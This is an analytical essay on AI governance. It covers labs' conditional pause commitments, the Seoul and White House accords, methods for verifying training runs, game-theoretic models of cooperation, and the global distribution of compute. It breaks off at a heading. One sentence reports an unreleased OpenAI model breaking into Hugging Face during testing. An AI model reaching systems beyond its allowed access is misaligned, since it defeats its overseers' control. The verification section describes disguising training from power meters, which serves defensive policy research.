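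OpenAI therefore accepted a real disadvantage while its competitors were free to continue. The framework may not be the only reason it stopped, though. During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that alone was a strong reason to stop. OpenAI also announced in August that it was rewriting the framework. It had already said in the 2025 text that it expected to do so before any model reached the Critical level, so the rules for the most dangerous models were provisional from the start. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. That requirement would also be risk-based, since it would apply to every run.

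### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, made a stronger promise. PC Gamer quotes its requirement that the company "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy matched levels of capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. The duty to pause therefore depended on risk, but a footnote in the October 2024 version let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

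Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the general duty to pause. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to reinforce what had worked and improve the rest. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

The fullest argument is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, those others would set the pace, the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and adds that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation of the problem.

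The current policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some of the unilateral part is still risk-based. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will maintain or improve its existing protections regardless of other companies. It says it cannot commit unilaterally to the industry-wide measures. The promises to delay training are now in an appendix and depend on competitors:

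| Situation | Promise | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, with delays as needed | Rests on Anthropic's own assessment of its competitors |
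| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Does not necessarily require delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research.

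Anthropic's promise for when it is in the lead depends on its strategic position. It applies when a pause would set the company back least, and it ends when Anthropic believes it has lost its lead. The promise to match careful competitors is closer to a condition that others also take part, but Anthropic has not fixed the terms in advance, and no outside body decides whether the competitors' arguments are good enough.

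Neither promise covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix leaves out, but it doesn't have to. Uncertainty also makes a delay less likely, because Anthropic needs clear or strong evidence before its duty to delay begins, and it admits it will often lack enough information. Under OpenAI's clause, by contrast, the safeguards stay in place when evidence about a rival is missing.

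If two evenly matched developers both adopt the matching promise, and each can already show that its risks are contained, each has to maintain that standard. If neither can show this, the promise doesn't require either to delay, so both can race ahead. The promise can therefore protect existing cooperation but cannot start it. This is the assurance problem that Martin described, in which each party would comply if it could trust the others to do so. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for third parties to govern all the relevant developers, with countries harmonizing their standards.

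In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic's earlier policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, an idea California later put into law. But he thinks Anthropic is now "basically giving up on hard commitments" in favour of arguments it finds reasonable itself.

Anthropic's best defence is that a pledge it would abandon under pressure is worth little, and that it has now said openly what it will do. It has also made it harder to justify its decisions by pointing to rivals. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because others pose similar risks, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and of the benefits of continuing. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

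The critic is still right that the policy gives other developers little to rely on. A promise that ends when a competitor catches up gives that competitor no assurance when it is deciding whether to pause. Anthropic may also publish a new version of the policy on the day it takes effect, so other developers are not guaranteed advance notice of changes. It issued five versions between February and July 2026. Most of the changes after February were small, but Anthropic's power to amend the policy alone and overnight undermines the assurance it gives others, as the same power would in an arms control treaty.

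### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, recommends certain measures to the whole industry because the company considers them much less effective unless all relevant developers take them. The company therefore says that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

This resembles a participation condition, but it does not specify how many developers must join or how similar their protocols must be, so Google decides both. A competitor that wanted Google to adopt a burdensome safeguard could not tell from the text what it would have to do in return. The same reasoning would support a general rule if the text set a number and a common standard. As the text stands, Google can relax its protocols whenever it finds other developers' efforts inadequate, so in practice the commitment is close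 to strategy-contingent.

### The Seoul commitments

Many of these companies had already signed a common text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed it at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, with thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

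The Seoul text is closer to Ruggie's definition of multilateralism than any single company's framework, because all the signatories accepted the same duties and no clause releases a company when a rival moves ahead. Its weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds. Anthropic's 2026 policy is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the Seoul promise, because it lets the company justify going ahead partly by the risks that others create. Anthropic could answer that it was always free to choose its own thresholds.

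Publication is the easiest of the Seoul commitments to check. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies. All 12 had signed in Seoul, so eight of the 20 signatories had apparently still not published one ten months after the deadline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise found that 12 companies had published or updated frameworks in 2025.

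The quality of the frameworks was lower still. Stelling and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored the 12 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52 per cent. These percentages depend on the researchers' choice of criteria and do not measure whether companies follow their frameworks. One gap is serious under any scoring, however. The companies generally did not specify the capability thresholds at which they would pause development, although in Seoul they had promised to stop in the extreme case.

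### The White House Accord

The American government has since obtained a common promise from a smaller group of six companies, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that companies should establish. They should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and have an internal team check that the controls work. An external auditor should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should oversee everyone involved and ensure that the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord creates no new legal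 requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding".

Amodei signed but described the Accord as only "a start", whereas David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu reported. The government became more insistent in October, when the new federal task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

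The Accord at first had no deadlines. In December the task force and the companies agreed on common ones, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. SpaceX appears in the December list in place of xAI.

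These duties apply to all six companies on the same deadlines, and none of the published commitments lapses if a competitor pulls ahead. But the companies have left themselves a good deal of discretion, since each writes its own minimum standards and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The duties also slow a company less than a pause would, because it can hire an auditor in December without delaying a training run. The Accord is therefore weak evidence that developers would keep a common rule when keeping it meant falling behind competitors.

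### The June withdrawal

On 12 June 2026, three months before the Accord, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, one of the signatories, to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The models returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6.

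An executive order of the same month had called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still presented Trump as an opponent of "onerous regulations". Lawfare's analysis nevertheless describes the outcome as a licensing system in practice.

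The withdrawal is the clearest sign that a government can compel a developer in a way that no international body could compel a state. Anthropic lost its best products for 19 days, and no clause in its own policy could have prevented it. The order was not arbitrary merely because it concerned one company and two models, since a court judgment also names a particular defendant. It would have applied a general rule if Commerce had used a standard that applied equally to the next model from OpenAI or Google. Other developers cannot tell whether such a standard exists, because the administration was still refusing in November to release information about its testing framework.

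The Accord's common terms have little force, and the June order, which did have force, had no public terms. Washington could combine legal force with common, public terms by requiring all six companies to meet one published standard before they continue a large training run. This legal duty would largely remove the antitrust problem, and no signatory would have to fear that another was quietly going ahead. The release clauses would still matter, because a competitor anywhere could trigger them. If a Chinese developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's framework would still allow OpenAI to lower any safeguards that went beyond the legal minimum.

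## Repeated dealings, visible conduct and lasting advantage

OpenAI and Anthropic made some of their promises depend on rivals because a developer that holds back alone may simply fall behind. Governments have the same worry about each other. The case for diffuse reciprocity is that they could hold back anyway, under a general rule, if each expected to do well enough out of it in the end. It has four premises:

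1. The parties will deal with each other repeatedly.
2. They can see one another's conduct well enough.
3. No single breach gives a lasting lead.
4. The benefits roughly even out over time.

Repeated dealings deter cheating only if the other parties notice a breach and can still respond to it. Whether the benefits even out depends mostly on how unequal the parties are, and a rule could fail because of that inequality even if the other three premises were true.

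### How many rounds are left

The United States and China can hardly avoid dealing with each other again. Trump and Xi met twice between September and November 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent had proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan before the first of those meetings. The Manhattan talks left chip export controls aside, which protects the alert system from the dispute over exports but also means the two governments have not agreed to use chips as a penalty if one of them abuses the system.

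Frequent meetings are not enough to sustain cooperation, though. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the weight w that players give to the next round's payoff depends partly on how likely that round is to happen, and some forecasters think few rounds are left.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its forecast dates forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term refers roughly to AI so capable that a company would choose it, with no human researchers, over the world's best human team without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

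Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. That estimate is too rough to be strong evidence, since METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had reached about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their forecasts had hardly changed, but three months later the forecasts had changed a great deal.

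Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). The two forecasts are of different events, since an AI that outperforms the best AI researchers could exist well before machines can do every job. But the forecasters still disagree, and a government deciding whether to sign an agreement has to take some view of that disagreement.

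The dates can be roughly converted into weights on next year's round. Suppose very capable AI would end the game, because nothing the parties had agreed would matter afterwards. If such AI has an even chance of arriving within a year, the weight is at most 0.5. That is exactly the threshold in the basic game, so any impatience would make cheating the better choice. If the even chance comes only by 2040, and the risk is the same every year, the weight is about 0.95, which is far enough above the threshold that cooperation is clearly worthwhile.

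The short forecast matters less if the parties can notice a breach and respond quickly, because a round lasts only as long as that takes. If it takes a month rather than a year, the same even chance of the game ending within a year leaves the weight at about 0.94.

Lifland and colleagues also assumed that nobody would deliberately slow down. An agreement that limited training would push back their forecast dates and give the parties more time to enforce it. But such an agreement is hard to start, because a government that expects it to collapse within months has no reason to expect the extra time.

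Very capable AI also may not end the repeated dealings between the United States and China. The two countries would still trade and could still harm each other. Their dealings would stop mattering only if one country became so powerful that it no longer needed the other's cooperation, or if people lost control of AI. Nobody knows when either might happen, so cooperation need not unravel backwards from a known final round.

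### Patience and hard bargaining

If Erdil is right and the parties have decades, general rules should be easier to enforce but may be harder to agree on. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that states have to settle the terms of a deal before they can enforce it, and that a long future gives them a reason to hold out for better terms.

In Fearon's model, two states prefer either of two deals to no deal, but they disagree about which is better. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give way, and both are worse off until they agree. Once they have a deal, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under its terms.

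Let the deals be worth x and y to the first state, with x the larger, on a scale where the two states' shares of any deal add up to 1. Let c₁ and c₂ be what each state loses per year without an agreement, and let r be the rate at which both discount the future, so that a low r means patience. If neither gives way at once, the expected delay in years is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

If two possible deals are worth 0.6 and 0.4 to the first state, and each state loses 0.2 a year without a deal, the states should expect to wait about 1.7 years at a discount rate of 10 per cent and more than 8 years at 2 per cent. Patient states wait longer because they gain more over the long run from better terms and lose less by waiting for them.

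This is a problem for standing norms on AI, whose appeal is that they last. Two governments that expect to keep the same compute threshold for thirty years will fight over where to set it, because it will help or hurt their companies every year. Fearon simplified by allowing only two possible deals, when negotiators can usually settle on something in between. But he noted that a new offer may require a new consensus among ministries and interest groups at home, which may be why governments often wait for each other.

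States could reduce this problem by agreeing to terms that expire while their relationship continues. Fearon observed that the same logic applies to deals of limited length, so states should hold out less when better terms would benefit them only briefly. If an AI threshold came up for renewal every two years, each side would have less to gain from any one negotiation, and the prospect of the next would still discourage cheating. Some incentive to hold out would remain, since the first threshold would probably become the starting point for the second.

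Fearon also concluded that states have no reason to bargain seriously if they expect that no deal would be enforceable. They can talk indefinitely or sign something they don't intend to keep. The vagueness of the US–China incident channel may therefore come from doubts about monitoring as much as from a lack of interest. In Fearon's model, enforcement becomes easier as the delay between a breach and the response shortens, and with no delay a state would gain nothing by cheating.

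### What outsiders can see

Others can easily see a public release, but not training or internal use. In the basic game, a player that hides its cheating collects 5 in every round until the others find out. With a weight of 0.9 on the next round, cooperation still earns more than cheating if they find out after six rounds, but not if they take seven.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' task into checking that a data centre has accurately declared its work, that it is doing no other work, and that there are no data centres the inspectors don't know about.

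Large hidden data centres are the easiest to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures size in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs a conspicuous cooling plant, so satellites can usually detect it. A hundred would fit in an ordinary-looking shipping container. If the owner is trying to hide the site, satellites cannot rule out even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The paper's estimate of what satellites can find rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

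If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed, a hidden site with ten thousand chips would need about 290 days to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations and about four years to match Grok 4's training compute. A site with a hundred thousand chips would reach the threshold in a month and match Grok 4 in five months. A small secret site would therefore be of little use for the largest training runs, but one with a hundred thousand chips would be a serious breach.

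Public records could miss such a site. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, they identify the companies that own 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but Epoch AI's survey of large data centres located only 15 per cent of the chips. Most of the rest are probably in ordinary commercial use, but perhaps a million would have no known owner even after a thorough search.

At a known site, inspectors could start with the electricity supply. About once a second during training, the chips compute hard and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on the supply to a whole facility and looked for this rhythm. When the operator did not try to hide the rhythm, they detected at least 96 per cent of training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent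 of cases without training.

They then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. The only one that worked against their method was varying the amount of work wildly from one step to the next. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day they still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also forced the operator to use 93 to 267 per cent more compute to get an equally good model, so a cheat who escaped detection would still lose much of the advantage of cheating.

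These numbers are good, but they have a major limitation because they come from simulated data centres. The meter also detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle can trigger it. False alarms would matter politically because each could start the kind of feud that Keohane described. At the rate that Kimpson and colleagues used for a full day, 0.1 per cent, a thousand innocent clusters would produce about one false alarm a day. Measurements on real hardware are only beginning. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses readings from a real Nvidia H200, but this is a single chip rather than a whole data centre.

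Such a meter would suit a ban on training better than a limit on it. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes checking that computers run only permitted models from checking that training stays within agreed restrictions. The second is arguably harder. Most of the norms that governments might plausibly accept, such as tests before a large run, would let training continue, so inspectors would need to know how much compute a run had used and perhaps what kind of model it had produced. Internal use is even harder to check, because an electricity meter would probably give similar readings whether a model was answering the public's questions or rewriting its developer's code.

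Chips could supply some of the missing detail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes secure areas inside chips such as the H100, which could let a developer prove facts about its work without revealing the model. It also notes that these areas do not yet support work spread over many chips, and frontier training uses thousands at once. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a coded fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a data centre, so that the operator can later show that its declared work matches the record. Developers might also evade checks at individual sites by splitting one training run across many small clusters, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats as the main difficulty in exempting small sites.

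Very little of this technology is ready. Baker and colleagues expected that cheats could get around the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress, but that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start with little preparation. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who had followed recent work but disclaims expertise, reached a similar conclusion in December 2026. On this account, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better tools, the data centres could be switched on again. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes only a small group of engineers working on the technology.

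### Inspection and secrets

Even good tools might not persuade governments to let inspectors in. An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a rival is complying may also see things worth stealing. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, takes this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, and cites the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union discussed inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, but Washington wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

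As Daley explains, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not the result of calculations about seismographs. AI could make that judgement harder, because better analysis helps inspectors both catch cheats and work out secrets from the same data. China's objection to giving outsiders access to model weights and training processes is a version of the Soviet one.

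The best answer is to ask for only as much access as checking the rule requires. A meter outside the building should reveal much less than an inspector using the computers inside, and a fingerprint of the traffic need not reveal its contents. It may also help if the US and China both design the tools. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, consider how the two countries could develop methods that both would trust. They accept that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

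### Two arms treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, shows the danger of leaving inspection for later. Its members promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. This rule could hardly be more general, but the treaty has no inspectors to check whether members follow it.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that officially did civilian work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Other governments were suspicious but had no right to inspect the site, and President Boris Yeltsin did not admit until 1992 that the military had been responsible.

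Without inspections, members that complied could not prove it either. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed it. A government that assumes its rival is cheating sees little reason to comply, even if the rival is complying.

The same two countries did much better with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700. Inspectors visited bases, and each side kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories. The inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. Relations had worsened for other reasons by then,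 so the timing does not prove that inspections had kept the treaty working. The treaty was also bilateral, so it is not evidence that a general rule would survive among many parties.

AI falls somewhere between the two cases. Satellites can find a large data centre and inspectors can watch its gate, as with a missile factory. But the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one, much as the same equipment can make a vaccine or a biological weapon, and inspectors at the gate would not see which the chips were doing.

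### A breach that wins for good

Governments already turn down rules on military AI for fear of helping an enemy. The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) describes a summit in Spain in February 2026 at which fewer than half of the countries represented signed a non-binding commitment, with the United States and China both declining. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma". But cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma relies on punishment, and a government that cheated and gained a lasting lead could ignore it.

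A small change to the game shows how much difference this makes. Mutual cooperation still pays 3 a round, and a breach still pays 5 once. But the breach now has a chance q of winning a lasting lead, worth 10 in every later round. If it fails, the cheat gets 1 in every later round, as before. The average later round is then worth 10q + (1 − q), or 1 + 9q, and the breach as a whole is worth

5 + w(1 + 9q)/(1 − w).

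Cooperation is worth 3/(1 − w). It is at least as good as the breach when

q ≤ (4w − 2)/(9w).

With a weight of 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and a breach is worth 14 + 81q, so cooperation holds only if q is below about 0.20. Enough patience sustains cooperation in the basic game, but here even unlimited patience raises the limit on q only to 2/9, or about 0.22, because a patient player cares more about both the lasting punishment and the lasting prize.

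The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the value of a lasting lead. If that lead were worth 100 a round, the limit at the same weight would be below 0.02. A government that thought AI could bring permanent military dominance might value a lead that highly, and would then be tempted by a very small chance of success.

There are good reasons to doubt that a breach would lead to anything so permanent. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. OpenAI previewed its first "reasoning" model in September 2024, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a comparable one four months later. A rival may also catch up by theft. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the model's weights.

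Imitation changes the calculation a good deal. Suppose a successful breach yields 10 a round until the others catch up, and 1 a round afterwards. The table shows the limit on q for a weight of 0.9.

| Rounds before the others catch up | Cooperation holds if q is no more than about |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (even certain success would not pay) |
| 3 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.30 |
| Never | 0.20 |

If every lead is temporary, a sufficiently patient government will always prefer to cooperate, however good its chances of getting ahead.

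But imitation may stop working. A stolen method doesn't come with the chips to use it. More importantly, an AI that speeds up AI research might widen a lead of a few months faster than anyone could close it. Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, disagree mainly about this. In Patel's transcript, Erdil gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will improve itself enormously on a fixed stock of chips over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent.

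q also depends on whether the cheat would get there first and stay ahead, so neither figure is an estimate of q by itself. Suppose the cheat had a 40 per cent chance of doing both if the explosion happened. Then q would be between 0.04 and 0.08 on Erdil's figures, low enough for cooperation to hold comfortably, and above 0.20 on Kokotajlo's, high enough for it to fail. So two informed people can reach opposite conclusions about whether a rule on training the same technology could last.

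Kokotajlo does not recommend cheating, because he thinks the winner would probably lose control of what it had built. In the game, if half of all successful breaches ended with the cheater losing control and getting nothing, the average prize would fall from 10 to 5 and the limit on q would rise to about 0.44. That helps only if governments believe in the danger, because a government that dismissed it would still expect a prize of 10, and its rivals would have to plan for that.

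Daley applies much the same reasoning to monitoring. He thinks two countries could plausibly agree to warn each other of large training runs if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a large lead could be decisive, the country ahead would have no incentive to give warnings, though the country behind would welcome them. The value of q therefore probably differs between governments. A government whose companies own most of the world's advanced chips has a much better chance of turning a breach into a lasting lead than one whose companies would first have to catch up.

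## Unequal compute and unequal interests

The United States has most of the world's AI compute. It would therefore give up more than any other country under a limit on large training runs, and it could probably manage better than the others without one. That casts doubt on the last premise of the case for diffuse reciprocity, that benefits roughly even out over time.

### Where the compute is

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has the newest shares by country, from October 2026. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. These figures come from customs records and data on domestic production. Customs records are useful here because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, as 何 explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026). 何 adds that the American share of new compute rose to 78 per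 cent in the first half of 2026, and that China has about 18 per cent of the chips but only 10 per cent of the computing power, partly because it relies on weaker chips. These extra figures need some caution because the article wrongly places Epoch AI at the University of Washington.

In an older Epoch AI count of chip clusters in May 2025, the United States had about three quarters of the total and China had 15 per cent. Germany, Japan and France had very little.

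The location of chips doesn't show who owns them, because American companies also keep chips in data centres abroad. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. In *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI estimates sales from company accounts, analysts and press reports, and then assigns the chips to buyers, so chips that OpenAI rents from Microsoft count as Microsoft's. It converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents by comparing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

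Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) instead estimates how much compute the leading developers could use at the end of 2025, regardless of who owned it. Its author considers these figures more tentative than the group's usual work.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | The electrical capacity it disclosed, 1.9 gigawatts |
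| Anthropic | 1 million or more | An internal OpenAI memo and a large Amazon site in Indiana |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Its data centres, mainly in Memphis |
| Google DeepMind | Probably just under half of Google's 4 to 5 million | Google's statement that about half its AI compute goes to its cloud business |
| Meta's AI laboratory | Probably fewer than OpenAI | Meta owned 2.3 million and also used them to recommend content and advertisements |

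China may have had little more computing power than OpenAI. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. Estimates of the smuggled amount range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and they exclude computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad.

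### A cap that restrains a handful

If governments banned training runs above 5×10^26 operations, about the size of the largest known run, the cap would be general in Ruggie's sense, but very few parties could break it. At the chip speed assumed earlier for hidden data centres, OpenAI could complete a run of that size in about nine days using all its chips. A country with 2,000 such chips would need about twenty years.

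Kenya, for example, could not have made the training runs the cap would forbid, but it would gain whatever safety the cap provided. It might value the cap highly, but it could not reciprocate American restraint with comparable restraint, so anything it offered in return would have to take another form.

The difficulty is much smaller among the leading American developers. If OpenAI holds back a training run this year, Anthropic can hold one back next year, and the sacrifices would be similar. The problem arises mainly between the United States and other countries, though China is an intermediate case.

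A fixed cap might become less one-sided over time. The computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If some of that growth reaches other countries, they will be able to carry out runs of 5×10^26 operations, and a promise that did not restrict them in 2026 may do so in 2030. This is the best case for treating the cap as diffuse reciprocity, because the United States would be restraining itself now in return for others' restraint later.

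But the negotiators would probably not leave the cap where it was. If they raised it as models improved, to restrict only the most capable ones, it would keep binding the same few developers. They have to choose between a cap that is adjusted to match the danger and one whose burdens spread to more developers over time.

### Mutual gain without equivalence

Suppose an agreement gives one of three parties a gain of 4 in each round and the other two a gain of 1 each. If the parties take turns receiving the larger gain, each has 6 after three rounds. If A receives it every time, A has 12 while B and C have 3 each. All three still benefit, since each would have had 0 without the agreement, but their benefits are not equivalent, and the gap widens with further rounds.

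B may still have good reason to stay, because 3 is better than 0. An agreement can therefore last without diffuse reciprocity, as long as each party does better inside it than outside. But B has no reason to be patient when things go wrong. A party that expects to receive 4 in a later round can accept a loss of 2 in one round. B never receives 4, and a single loss of 2 would wipe out its gains from two ordinary rounds.

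Ruggie noted that even partners who settle accounts bilaterally need only a balance they both accept, so equivalent returns need not be equal. If A had contributed four times as much as B, both might regard returns of 12 for A and 3 for B as fair. Under a training cap, contributions and benefits may not match in this way. The United States would contribute most of the restraint, but if it shared the resulting safety equally with everyone else, its net gain could be the smallest. Its gain could also be the largest, if the cap kept rivals from overtaking it. Governments would have to work out which was true before they could agree on who owed whom.

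### The unequal game

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how inequality affects enforcement. With equal payoffs, both players needed to give the next round a weight of at least 0.5. Suppose instead that the strong party gets T = 8 for cheating, R = 3 for mutual cooperation and P = 2 once cooperation has collapsed, while the weak party gets 4, 3 and 0.

The condition for cooperation is still w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The strong party needs a weight of at least 5/6, or about 0.83, while the weak party needs only 1/4. At a weight of 0.75, cooperation is worth 12 to each party. Cheating is worth 14 to the strong party but only 4 to the weak one, so only the strong party would break the agreement.

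Here P represents the strong party's outside option, meaning what it can secure for itself without the agreement. If the other payoffs stay the same, the patience it needs rises with P:

| Strong party's outside option | Weight it must give the next round |
|---|---|
| 0 | At least 0.63 |
| 1 | At least 0.71 |
| 2 | At least 0.83 |
| 2.5 | At least 0.91 |
| 3 | No weight below 1 is enough |

The last row follows from a little algebra. When P is 3, cheating brings 8 once and then 3 in every later round, which comes to

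8 + 3w/(1 − w) = 5 + 3/(1 − w).

Cooperation is worth 3/(1 − w) to the strong party, so cheating is worth 5 more, however patient it is. The others can't deter it from cheating, because their punishment leaves it as well off as the agreement did. If it got more than 3 per round under punishment, it would do better never to sign.

These payoffs are invented, but the evidence on chips suggests that the United States has a good outside option. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the Chinese technology company, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. Other governments have little compute to withhold, but they could try to deter a breach by tying the cap to something else the United States needs from them, such as minerals or export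 markets.

### Relative gains

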